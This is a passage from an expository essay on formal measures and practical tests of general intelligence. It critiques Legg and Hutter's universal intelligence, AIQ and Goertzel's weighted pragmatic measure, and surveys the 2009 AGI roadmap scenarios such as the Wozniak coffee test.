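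A bad choice of machine does less harm to a system that only makes predictions. When such a system predicts the next letter of a text, it sees the letter whether or not it was right, so a bad choice leads to only a limited number of mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. With the wrong weights, AIXI could keep predicting only one binary digit in three correctly, when tossing a coin would get half right.

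The choice of machine also affects the score. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights. They also prove that for any computable policy, some machine gives it a score close to the maximum, so even "do nothing" can rank as almost the most intelligent policy. They call their results "entirely negative" and describe Legg and Hutter's measure as "entirely subjective". They conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but that it is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine. This is a considerable concession from Hutter, who invented AIXI and helped devise the measure.

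A defender can answer that nobody would choose such a perverse machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that their examples should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but showed that his method does not produce a ranking. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard, and dogmatic machines might still qualify. In the example above, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction may also be short, because its length depends partly on the complexity of the policy, and "do nothing" is about as simple as a policy can be.

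Leike and Hutter's theorems do not show that two sensible machines would give real agents very different scores. But deciding whether a machine is sensible requires judging which environments should be easy to describe. That is close to the judgment about chemistry and doors that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

The dependence on the machine is still a problem for AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, repeats that a bad choice of weights can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that more exploration helps. One way to explore is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to how likely it seems and acts for a while as if it were the true one. However, Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent that has to try actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful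 or dangerous. Improving the agent also does not fix the measure, because the weights in the formula still come from the chosen machine.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition, including those based on maximizing reward, and prefers one that combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. The dogmatic AIXI shows why someone might want to separate these abilities. It learns to predict the results of its own policy very well, but benefits little because it never tries anything else. Chen also argues that most existing definitions are impractical to test, and this is true of universal intelligence because its score can't be computed.

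### Tests that a computer can run

A computable test of this general kind existed before Legg and Hutter published their formula. In the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo developed the C-test, in which the test-taker gives the next letter in sequences that a computer has generated and graded by complexity. An easy sequence is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. In a harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, the letters alternate between a sequence that goes backward from a, wrapping around to z, and one that goes forward from a in steps of two, so the answer is g.

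People's C-test results correlated closely with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. This did not show that the test would work on machines. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), two researchers wrote simple programs in 2003 that did about as well as a person on IQ tests. The C-test also leaves out action. Legg and Hutter object that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

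Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to turn universal intelligence into a test that involves action. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time, adapted from one by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Levin defines a program's complexity as its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30, while a 26-bit program that finishes in 4 steps has a complexity of 28. Programs that run forever no longer matter, because we can give up on any program once its running time alone makes it more complex than one we have already found. For environments, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use the longest time the program takes to respond to an action, over a limited number of rounds.

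They also discard environments that can't be used to compare agents, such as one that always gives the same reward. At every point in the test, the agent must be able to affect its reward within a set number of rounds. This excludes the dogmatic environment, where nothing the agent does after disobeying changes its reward, but it also excludes many familiar games. In checkers, for example, a player can reach a position where every move loses. The game would qualify only if the scoring were changed, perhaps by giving credit for losing slowly.

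Their final proposal is an "anytime" test, which adjusts its difficulty to the test-taker's level. The examiner can stop at any moment and still have an estimate of the score, though a longer test gives a better one. They intended it for people, animals and machines of any speed. Adapting the difficulty avoids keeping a capable agent on trivial environments for hours, and nobody has to set the difficulty in advance.

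Legg and Veness stay closer to the original formula and call their version the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generate programs at random and use each one as an environment. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so the sampling already applies the formula's weights, and the AIQ is the agent's average reward. They adapt BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They also run every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

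They tested six kinds of agent. The weakest acted at random. The next, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, is a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

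When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI first, the three Q-learners next, and then Freq and the random agent. MC-AIXI did comparatively worse in shorter trials, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The result therefore depends on trial length, which the environments determined in the original formula. MC-AIXI also scored higher when it ran more simulations before each action.

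These results are encouraging, but the agents were all fairly simple and the researchers already had a good idea of the right order. The only evidence that the test measures intelligence is that the results matched their expectations. Changing the size of the symbol set and the layout of the machine's output had little effect on the results, but every variation was a version of BF. Legg and Veness describe the dependence on the machine as perhaps the "most worrying" potential problem with universal intelligence, and admit that they have only one data point. They find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first machine they tried.

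They also mention an experiment in which other researchers compared people with a simple Q-learning program in small, randomly generated environments. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that this was because of the environments, since simple random patterns suit algorithms better than humans. Their explanation is reasonable, but BF programs could have a similar problem, because many of the programs they looked at that were about 30 symbols long seemed incomprehensible to them.

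A more complex reference machine might suit people better. Legg and Veness suggest that it could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, or even resemble the real world so closely that each challenge was weighted by its actual likelihood. If lecturers and websites were already part of the machine, a university could have a fairly short program and therefore a substantial weight. Legg and Veness chose BF because such a machine would be far harder to build. Its designers would also have to decide which parts of the world to include. Goertzel's 2010 formula makes this kind of decision explicit by letting the user choose the weights.

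## Pragmatic general intelligence: choosing the weights

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) starts from Legg and Hutter's measure but lets the user decide which goals and environments count, and how much. Goertzel wanted a notion closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are somewhat general but also specialized for particular goals and environments.

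He also had an engineering reason. In *A Formal Model of Intelligent Agents*, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) complain that highly general models such as Hutter's have yielded few specific lessons for building an AGI.

### The formula

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the 2010 definition. In slightly simplified notation, an agent's *pragmatic general intelligence* is

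Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

As before, π is the agent and μ is an environment. The new symbols are g, a goal, and T, a period of time. We add up the results for every combination of environment, goal and period.

The first factor, ν (nu), is the weight of the environment. A user might give a university website a weight of 0.6 and a chess server 0.1. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment's simplicity determines its weight. Goertzel lets the user choose those weights or any others.

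The second factor, γ (gamma), is the weight of a goal within an environment. Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment, so they would count a university where grades matter and one where friendships matter as two environments. Goertzel treats them as one environment with two goals. If the user gives grades a weight of 0.8 and friendships 0.2, and the university has a weight of 0.6, then getting good grades there has an overall weight of 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The agent receives its current goal as an input, as a household robot might receive different instructions each day. A goal is a function that converts the history so far into a reward. For grades, the function might return 0 until the transcript arrives, and then 1 for an A and 0.75 for a B.

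The third factor, τ (tau), is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a school term is a sensible period for judging a grade, but five minutes is not. This deals with the problem of the quick agent and the explorer, since the goal now determines how long each has.

V is the total reward the agent can expect in the period. Because it is a total, the result depends on how many points each task offers as well as on the weights. Suppose a robot can earn a point for every minute of tidying, while a student earns at most one point at the end of a course. With equal weights, an hour of tidying could add as much as 60 courses, so someone has to put the rewards on a common scale first.

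In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, a paper about testing people, animals and machines on the same tasks, Hernández-Orallo (2018) warns that an average over different tasks may be meaningless if their results are not comparable. He prefers to set an acceptable level of performance for each task and compare tasks by how difficult it is to reach that level. This helps, but someone still has to decide which levels on different tasks are equivalent, such as whether a tidy kitchen corresponds to a B or an A in statistics.

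### Two agents and three tasks

Suppose all rewards run from 0 to 1 and the user cares about online course grades, household chores and chess. Agent A scores 0.9 on courses, 0.1 on chores and 0.2 on chess. Agent B scores 0.6 on each.

| Weights for courses, chores and chess | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| One third each | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

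In the first row, agent A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.59, just below B. With equal weights, B scores much higher than A. The last row puts all the weight on courses, as Goertzel's 2007 example did, and there A scores much higher than B.

The ranking in the first row is also very sensitive to the weights. If we raise the weight of courses from 0.60 to 0.62 and reduce the other two in proportion, A overtakes B by 0.606 to 0.600. It is hard to justify choosing 0.60 rather than 0.62. The ranking would stay the same under every choice of weights only if one agent did at least as well as the other on all three tasks.

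Legg and Hutter rejected a fixed discount rate because they wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions", but Goertzel's formula gives a different definition for every set of weights. By 2021 he doubted that any single number could capture intelligence as a whole, and described success at goals as only one aspect of it.

Legg and Hutter's own formula also requires someone to choose the reference machine. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed how much depends on that choice seven years before Leike and Hutter published their results. His *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) gives a simple recipe for making any environment count for half of the total.

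Suppose we choose an online statistics course and design a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces it. That program has a weight of 1/2. If a program begins with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1, the machine runs forever and produces nothing. If it begins with eleven 0s, the machine ignores them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. Every other environment needs at least eleven extra bits, so their combined weight is less than a thousandth. An agent's universal intelligence on this machine is therefore almost exactly half of what it earns in the course.

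This is a pragmatic definition in disguise. Goertzel's version at least puts the weights where other people can see them and object.

### Where could the weights come from?

Legg and Hutter couldn't give every environment the same weight, which might seem fairest, because their class of environments is infinite. Hibbard considers a finite class. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, and suggests using only environments with a limited number of internal states. Complex environments can then count as much as simple ones, or more. He sees an argument for giving them more weight. Occam's razor favors short answers, but an environment is more like a question, and longer questions tend to be harder.

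However, equal weights can make the measure useless. Suppose a class contains every possible slot machine of a certain size that has two buttons, pays either $1 or nothing for each press, and never returns to an earlier state. For each machine that pays when the player presses a particular button in a particular state, there is an otherwise identical machine that doesn't. The player can't tell the two apart before pressing the button, and afterward the machine never returns to that state. So whatever the player has learned, half of the machines pay on the next press and half don't, and a genius would average 50 cents a press, the same as someone who tosses a coin.

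Hibbard proves that this holds for every agent in such a class. His result is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for optimization methods. The condition that a machine never repeats a state is less artificial than it sounds, because, as Hibbard points out, the physical universe never repeats itself exactly either. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. In the slot machines, past results don't help an agent predict future ones, so intelligence gives no advantage.

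A useful measure therefore has to favor environments in which experience helps. Hibbard suggests writing them as programs in an ordinary programming language that uses numbers, with a minimum and a maximum length. Short programs of this kind usually respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world does. If you push a door slightly harder, it moves slightly faster. The minimum length stops a handful of very short programs from dominating the score. The proposal is sensible, but Hibbard chose the language because it resembles our world, and he accepts that our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we develop by using our minds in that world.

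Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, proposed measuring the simplicity of a goal or environment by how easily a community of agents with bodies could communicate it to one another. By this standard, fetching a ball is simple because one person can point to the ball and act out the rest. A short program that produces a meaningless pattern of symbols might be simple for a computer but hard to explain to a person. Goertzel hoped to avoid a measure that was too mathematically general or too focused on humans. But what is easy to communicate depends on the community. Getting good grades, for example, would have less weight in a community without schools because it would be harder to explain there.

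Hernández-Orallo first looked for a more neutral solution. The program of AGI-10, the 2010 conference where Goertzel presented his formula, lists a talk by Hernández-Orallo about a "(hopefully) unbiased" universal class of environments. In 2011, he and several colleagues took a more realistic approach. They accepted the criticism that on many reference machines, an agent would almost never meet another agent. They proposed weights inspired by biological evolution, so that success would depend partly on dealing with other creatures that had survived. A university would probably get more weight under this scheme than under Legg and Hutter's, since much of it consists of other people. But they conceded that nobody could calculate the weights, and suggested building tests in stages, in which agents that passed one stage would take part in the tests for the next.

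One could also base the weights on what real systems do. Goertzel describes how to estimate his measures by observing a person, an animal or a machine in its actual environment. Any such estimate requires a record of the system's environments, the goals it pursues in each and how well it achieves them. For example, a student who spends 60% of her working time on courses, 30% on chores and 10% on chess would have the weights in the first row of the table.

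This seems less arbitrary than inventing the weights, but it can't settle which of two systems is more intelligent. If each system supplies its own weights, Deep Blue gets a nearly perfect score because it only plays chess. A fair comparison needs the same weights for both, so someone has to decide whose life to take them from. Goals are also hard to observe. A father who loses at chess to his six-year-old daughter may be playing badly, or he may be skillfully letting her win.

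### Should computing effort count?

Goertzel's second measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides the agent's expected success by the computing resources it uses. He combines memory, running time and energy into a single quantity, Q. Suppose agent A uses 2 units of Q on each task and agent B uses 3. With the weights in the first row of the table, A's efficiency is 0.59/2, or 0.295, while B's is 0.60/3, or 0.20. A now scores clearly higher, although B is slightly more successful.

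Legg and Hutter oppose this kind of adjustment. Besides giving the example of the rat with a small brain, they criticize W. D. Smith's definition, which allows only problems that a computer can solve in a time that does not grow too fast as the problem gets bigger. They agree that a practical test might need this restriction but see no reason to put it in the definition. If a breakthrough enabled machines to solve some of the harder problems that Smith left out, we would surely call those machines more intelligent, but his definition would not count the improvement.

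Goertzel thinks real intelligence gets its character from limited resources, which force agents to use shortcuts suited to the goals and environments they actually meet. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue that any general intelligence with limited resources will therefore combine general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and surroundings in which it developed. Wang has long held that limited resources belong in the definition of intelligence, and Hibbard finds his argument convincing.

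Legg and Hutter measure what an agent can achieve. Goertzel also measures the computational resources it uses, but he keeps the two measures separate, so a user who agrees with Legg and Hutter can ignore resource use.

Hernández-Orallo argues that an examiner can take speed into account without knowing how long the agent's program is or how many steps it takes. The examiner only needs to check whether the agent acts properly in due time. In a live seminar, an agent that needs a week to think of a reply will fail because the discussion will be over. Such deadlines penalize slowness exactly as much as it matters in the task. They don't penalize an agent for using a lot of electricity, though, which may matter to an employer who pays the bill.

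More strangely, dividing by Q can reward an agent for giving up. The 2021 formula multiplies the agent's average success by its average of 1/Q, regardless of whether the attempts with low Q were the ones that succeeded. Suppose one agent always uses 100 units on a task and always succeeds. Its score is 1/100, or 0.01. A second agent tosses a coin before each attempt. On heads it uses 100 units and succeeds, and on tails it gives up after 1 unit and fails. Its average success is 0.5 and its average of 1/Q is 0.505, so its score is about 0.25, which is 25 times the first agent's score.

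We can easily fix this by dividing the result of each attempt by the effort spent on it, which lowers the second agent's score to 0.005, half of the first agent's. But the new measure still strongly favors mediocre work that takes little effort. An agent that scores 0.1 with 1 unit of effort beats one that scores 0.9 with 10.

Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids division. We can report success and electricity use separately, and say that one agent beats another only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Agent A uses less electricity and agent B is more successful, so neither beats the other. This is less convenient than a single score, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how much electricity a better grade is worth.

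### Measuring generality

An agent could get a high score by excelling at one heavily weighted task, so Goertzel proposed a separate measure of generality. In 2010 he said it would allow a rigorous distinction between general and narrow AI, and in 2021 he called it *intellectual breadth*.

To calculate an agent's breadth, we multiply its efficiency on each task by the task's weight and find each task's share of the total. The breadth is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. With three tasks, the entropy ranges from zero, when the whole total comes from one task, to about 1.58 bits, when each task contributes equally.

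Suppose our two agents use the same effort on every task and the tasks have equal weights. Agent B gets a third of its total from each task, so its breadth is 1.58 bits. Agent A gets 75% from courses, 8% from chores and 17% from chess, so its breadth is about 1.04 bits. This fits the impression that B is more general.

Goertzel notes that breadth is largely independent of ability. An agent that scored 0.01 on all three tasks would be just as broad as B, so breadth is useful only alongside the main score.

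The breadth measure can give odd results when the weights are unequal. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, agent B's breadth falls to about 1.30 bits, because most of its total comes from courses. An agent that scored 0.1 on courses, 0.2 on chores and 0.6 on chess would count as broader than B, with the maximum of 1.58 bits, because its lower scores on the more heavily weighted tasks make all three tasks contribute equally to its total.

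The result also depends on how finely the user divides the tasks. If we treat online courses as one task, an agent that can do nothing else has a breadth of zero. If we count 100 courses separately and the agent does equally well in all of them, its breadth is about 6.6 bits, far more than B's. Both descriptions of the agent are accurate. Goertzel's measure precisely distinguishes general from narrow programs once someone has listed the tasks, but people who disagree about whether a program is narrow may well disagree about the list.

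### The missing proof

In 2007, Goertzel described proving that good grades and online universities are complex as tedious. The proof would be harder than he suggested, and it might not establish what he needed.

We would first have to model the university by specifying every page the agent can see, every action it can take, and how lecturers and classmates respond. Then we would have to define the grade as a function of the agent's history. Finally, we would have to prove that both the university and the goal are complex.

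The second step raises the question of whether the lecturer belongs to the environment or the goal. If she is part of the environment, the goal is very simple, because it only involves reading the transcript and converting the letter into a number. If the goal includes her judgment of the essay, it becomes extremely complex and the environment becomes simpler. Someone could therefore make "good grades" a simple or complex goal without changing the course.

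For the last step, we need to choose a measure of complexity. Suppose we use Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest program that simulates the university. We can easily prove an upper limit by writing a working simulation. If it is 5 million bits long, the university's complexity is at most 5 million bits. To prove that the university is complex, we have to show that no much shorter program could simulate it.

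In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin proved a theorem that limits what we can show. If a fixed, consistent set of axioms is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs, then there is some number of bits such that nobody can use those axioms to prove that any particular object has a complexity greater than that number.

To see why, imagine a program that goes through all possible proofs one by one, looking for a proof that some particular object has a complexity of more than a million bits. If it finds one, it prints the object and stops. This program could be short, say 10,000 bits. But if it ever printed an object, that object would have a 10,000-bit program, so its complexity could not be more than a million bits. The axioms would have proved something false, and running the program would prove the opposite, so the axioms would be inconsistent. If the axioms are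 consistent, the program never finds such a proof.

This is surprising because complex objects are extremely common. There are far fewer programs of up to a million bits than there are files of 2 million bits, so nearly all of those files have a complexity of more than a million bits. But we can't prove this for any particular file. Stronger axioms may raise the limit, but they can't remove it.

The consequence for Goertzel's proof is an inference from the theorem, not a published result. A model of a university that runs for a fixed number of rounds is a finite object, so the theorem applies to it. If its complexity is above the limit for our axioms, we can't prove how complex it is, however much tedious work we do. We might still prove that its complexity is at least some much lower figure, such as a few hundred bits, but many trivial things are that complex.

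The theorem may not apply to a measure that limits running time. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces the object within a billion steps, we could run every shorter program for a billion steps and confirm that none produces it. Levin's measure, which also counts running time, allows a similar check. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit, so for a million-bit object no computer could ever finish. The proof would exist in principle, but nobody knows a general way to find a shorter proof.

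Goertzel's own measure of complexity is a better solution. It counts patterns, and we can prove that a pattern exists by pointing to it. In the file of repeated "AB"s, a 20-character instruction replaces 10,000 characters. The formula in Goertzel's 2021 paper gives the pattern's strength as the proportion saved, (10,000 − 20)/10,000, or 0.998. If we measure everything by its length as written, we don't have to show that no shorter description exists, so Chaitin's theorem is no obstacle. Proving that a university is complex in this sense does seem "tedious", because we would have to list its regularities, such as the common layout of its course pages or the way lecturers respond to a missing bibliography, without counting any of them twice.

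Even a successful proof would leave a gap, because a complex environment is not necessarily a difficult one. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that relates actions to observations in rich ways but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Similarly, an online university could have thousands of elaborate courses and give every student an A. It would be as complex as a strict university, but a program that submitted blank pages would get perfect grades.

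Goertzel would do better to prove that good grades are difficult to get. Hernández-Orallo defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it and check that it works. In base 2, a task that needs about a million such steps has a difficulty of 20, and one that needs a billion has a difficulty of 30. The university that gives everyone an A would have a very low difficulty, since almost the first thing we tried would work. Difficulty also depends on what counts as acceptable, so an A average would usually be more difficult than a C average. To prove that a real course is difficult, we would still have to rule out every easy way to get a good grade, including those that no lecturer has thought of.

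The 2010 formula doesn't need any of these proofs. Goertzel says it captures the idea of achieving complex goals in complex environments, but the weights now determine what counts as complex. The user can give good grades a weight of 0.6 without further justification, and the formula would also allow a weight of 0.6 for tic-tac-toe.

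## The 2009 AGI roadmap: scenarios in place of a formula

The year before Goertzel presented his formula, he and Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee organized a workshop in Knoxville to start work on a roadmap to AGI. The participants met in October 2009 and began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded narrow program could not. According to the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account, the classic example was the Turing test, but critics thought it was too hard and tested the wrong thing, since a machine also has to fool a judge.

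*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Goertzel and nine others, 2012) presents the results of the 2009 roadmap effort. It proposes a set of *scenarios* instead of a single measure. Each scenario consists of tasks, an environment in which to do them, and assumptions about how the agent interacts with that environment.

The 2009 AGI roadmap specified tasks and environments together because changing the environment can change a task a great deal. Its example was two competitions for self-driving cars, one in a desert and one in a city. Much of the desert software was probably useful in the city too, but the teams had to rethink what driving involved.

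### Why not use a formula?

Adams and colleagues knew about universal intelligence and Goertzel's variant of it, but objected that even an agreed mathematical definition of general intelligence would not specify what "human-level" means. Human intelligence is less general than AIXI's, much less specialized than a chess program's, and biased toward the environments in which it develops. Nobody had worked out how to describe those environments formally in any detail.

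This is a serious problem for Goertzel's formula too. A user can choose a weight for a kitchen or a classroom, but someone still has to define these environments mathematically.

The group also thought human intelligence was too varied to measure comprehensively and in fine detail. One person may be far better with words than with numbers, and two people with the same overall score may have very different strengths. The group settled for AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's pragmatic goal of a machine that could learn the jobs people do for pay, and used scenarios as milestones toward it.

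### Filtering out narrow programs

The roadmap bases its criteria for a suitable scenario on a list in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010) of eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. Laird and Wray derived twelve requirements for the design of an AGI from these characteristics. They suggested that the requirements were necessary but did not assume they were sufficient.

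A household robot would encounter all eight characteristics. A kitchen contains many kinds of objects that affect one another, and it changes while the robot works. Some regularities play out over minutes, such as milk coming to a boil, and others over weeks, such as the family's shopping trips. People help or get in the way, and they ask for a variety of chores, some of them new. The robot can perceive and do only so much at once, its computing power is limited, and it works for years without starting over for each task.

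Adams and colleagues made the list slightly stricter by requiring an open environment, so that an agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events. They also wanted objects whose internal structure takes some effort to represent. They expected the full list to rule out most narrow approaches at the outset.

Chess shows how the filter works. It has an opponent who affects the result, and its patterns range from two-move traps to plans that take most of a game. But it has only six kinds of pieces and its rules never change, so a chess program can rely on the kind of fixed library that the group wanted to exclude.

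They did not apply the filter very strictly to their own scenarios. In one, a machine works through an elementary school's reading curriculum. They admit that this environment is not directly dynamic, but argue that the machine has to reason about dynamic events in the stories. They also admit that the tasks are fixed, but say that each is novel to the machine when it first reaches it. By that standard, every unfamiliar chess position is a novel task too. The list is a useful reminder of what a scenario may be missing, but people can still easily disagree about which scenarios qualify.

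### The scenarios

| Scenario | Environment | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Many games, including some its developers have never seen | Learn each game and score well |
| Preschool | A real or virtual room with blocks, balls and a circle of chairs | Show abilities like a young child's |
| Reading | Schoolbooks, starting with picture books | Pass the tests that children take |
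| Stories and scenes | Stories, cartoons, films or plays | Understand them and retell them in another form |
| School | A high school classroom | Make progress like a human student's |
| Coffee | A stranger's home | Make a cup of coffee and serve it |

Adams and colleagues announce seven scenarios but describe only these six, in both the published article and their draft. The seventh may be Nilsson's goal, which appears alongside the six on their map of milestones. Or they may have counted the preschool twice, since they separate the robot and virtual versions in their sample tasks.

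The map has two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages of child development, from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other is based on Lev Vygotsky's work on how children learn from other people and from their culture. The group placed each scenario according to how much development it required, but did not draw a route between them, because research teams work on abilities in different orders. Teams that use formal logic often start with language and reasoning, while robotics teams often start with perception and movement. Machines also don't have to gain abilities in the order children do, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion although it could not do most of what a toddler can.

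The video-game scenario has the most precise rules. Every system gets the same interface, made up of the game's picture and sound and a controller, and cannot look at the game's code. It has to work out what the game is about by pressing buttons, and the game's own score is its reward. Examiners record how well it does and how long it takes to learn. Most importantly, some of the games must be unknown to the developers. Otherwise, a team could write a separate program for each game. The 2026 benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also uses unknown games. The group thought that even Pong, in which players bat a ball across the screen, might be too hard to start with.

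In the preschool, examiners can adapt tests that psychologists already use with children. For example, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the agent has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. The right answer is the red box, so an agent that reports where the ball actually is will get it wrong. A programmer who expected this exact question could store the answer, so the test is more informative if the examiners invent a new version.

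### A student who doesn't need to see or hear

In the school scenario, the agent joins a real high school class through a virtual-reality interface. Monitoring equipment tracks what happens in the classroom and sends it to the agent as symbols, for example a message that the student in the second row has raised her hand. The agent also receives its textbooks as symbols. It does not have to process video, recognize speech or gestures, keep its balance or avoid obstacles. Its classmates see it as an avatar in a virtual classroom on a big screen.

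The agent still has to learn as well as a human student does. In one sample task, it starts with a few basic concepts, such as numbers and variables, and learns to solve a textbook's problems with the techniques the book teaches. It also has to understand other people's minds and deal with the social relationships in the class. Examiners look at how it approaches problems as well as whether it solves them. They may also survey the other students about its behavior and measure whether its presence affects how much its classmates learn.

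This arrangement falls between Goertzel's online university and his robot on a campus. Researchers can work on learning and reasoning without waiting for better cameras or legs, and can add perception later to make the test harder.

But the interface may interpret some of the scene for the agent. If the equipment cannot interpret the classroom, hidden staff do it without the students' knowledge, and the agent's social score then depends partly on their interpretation. Suppose a student named Maria says "Great answer" sarcastically. If a staff member enters "Maria praises the agent", the agent has little chance of noticing the sarcasm, but if he enters "Maria mocks the agent", he has already recognized it for the agent.

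### The Wozniak coffee test

In the coffee scenario, no one can translate the world into symbols for the robot. MIRI traces the scenario to a July 19, 2007 *PC World* interview with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. He predicted that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The participant who wrote the Foresight account turned this prediction into a test.

Testers leave the robot at the door of a typical house or apartment. It must ring or knock, explain why it is there, and wait to be invited in. Then it must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make a cup to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It can ask questions, and will sometimes have to, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots.

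The task is difficult because it combines many skills and nobody has set up the problem beforehand. The householder may point and say that the coffee is "in that cabinet over there". The robot has to avoid people, furniture and pets. If it has knocked on the wrong door, it should notice and respond appropriately. If equipment is missing, it should work out which parts it can do without. A drip pot works without its top, but a percolator doesn't. Adams and colleagues estimate that a 10-year-old who had practiced in various homes for a week would succeed in the vast majority of houses.

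They say the test would be extremely difficult to cheat on. A robot could carry a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but kitchens and containers vary so much that programming the movements for each one would be prohibitively expensive. They argue that the only reasonably economical approach is to build a robot that can learn, which could also learn similar chores. Engineers might map a campus in advance, but they couldn't map the house because they don't know which one the robot will visit.

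The Foresight Institute account gives a stranger version of this argument. It concedes that programmers could hand-code most of the skills, but says it would be much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot. The lower cost is a good reason for a company that sells coffee not to hand-code them, but a weaker one for a team that wants to be the first to pass a famous test, since the publicity may be worth far more than the coffee.

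The test also gained importance between the workshop and publication. The account describes it as a *pons asinorum*, a hurdle that any AGI with a body should be able to clear. The term is a traditional name for an early proposition in Euclid's geometry that weak students could not get past. The published article treats the test as equivalent to the Turing test, and MIRI lists it among operational definitions of AGI, although it considers a university degree probably more demanding. The earlier description seems more sensible, because a robot would need to make coffee to be a good substitute for a person at home, but it might manage that and still be unable to help a child with algebra.

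The description also omits how many houses the robot must visit, which greatly affects what a success shows. A robot that succeeds in one house out of five has a 20% chance of passing in a single house. If its makers try three houses and publish only the best video, the chance that the video shows a success rises to 49%. A video from the makers' own kitchen is even weaker evidence, because that kitchen is familiar. If independent testers instead choose 50 houses at random and the robot succeeds in 45, its true success rate is probably within about eight points of 90%.

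### The big switch statement

In programming, a *switch statement* runs different code depending on its input. A programmer could use one to combine a chess program, a translation program and hundreds of others into a system that picks the right program for each task. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach. The system might pass a long list of tests, such as the 1,000 tasks that Ratcliff suggested in 2007, even though each program in it could do only its own job.

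The roadmap does not rule out that human intelligence works like this, and it points out that many of the abilities on its list involve learning. A program that can learn any card game from its rules is more impressive than one that plays only bridge, even if a switch statement selects it. This is a fair reply, but it depends on examiners setting tasks that really require learning.

The roadmap's main way to discourage systems built for one specific test is to limit what examiners announce in advance. It recommends a few dozen related tasks, each moderately broad, in an environment drawn from a moderately broad class. Developers might know that their system will have to learn from a textbook, but not which one. A programmer could store the answers to all 500 problems in a single known algebra book, but if the examiners could pick any textbook, the sensible approach would be to build a system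 that learns from textbooks.

This defense is weaker against language models, which may have trained on many published textbooks before the examiners choose one, so the examiners might need to write a new book. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar problem with current benchmarks, whose questions are fixed in advance. Developers end up tuning their models to those questions, at least indirectly. The article proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" instead, in which a judge designs the tasks and the machine is given no information about them beforehand.

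Keeping the environment secret makes it harder to compare systems. Adams and colleagues warn that other researchers cannot easily repeat an experiment unless its tasks and environment are well specified. If one robot visits a tidy preschool and another a chaotic one, the worse robot may score higher. Testing both in the same large sample of preschools would solve this, if the developers did not know which preschools were in it. But this costs more, and examiners need a new sample once developers have seen the old one.

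It is also hard to know whether a challenge is broad enough. In their 2011 post, Goertzel and Wigmore discuss making coffee, understanding stories, passing the reading curriculum and learning arbitrary video games. For each, some researchers believed that only a system well on the way to AGI could succeed, while others suspected that a narrow program could. Goertzel and Wigmore thought the only way to settle the matter was for a lot of people to try very hard for a long time. This is more cautious than the roadmap's claim about cheating on the coffee test, although Goertzel co-wrote the roadmap too.

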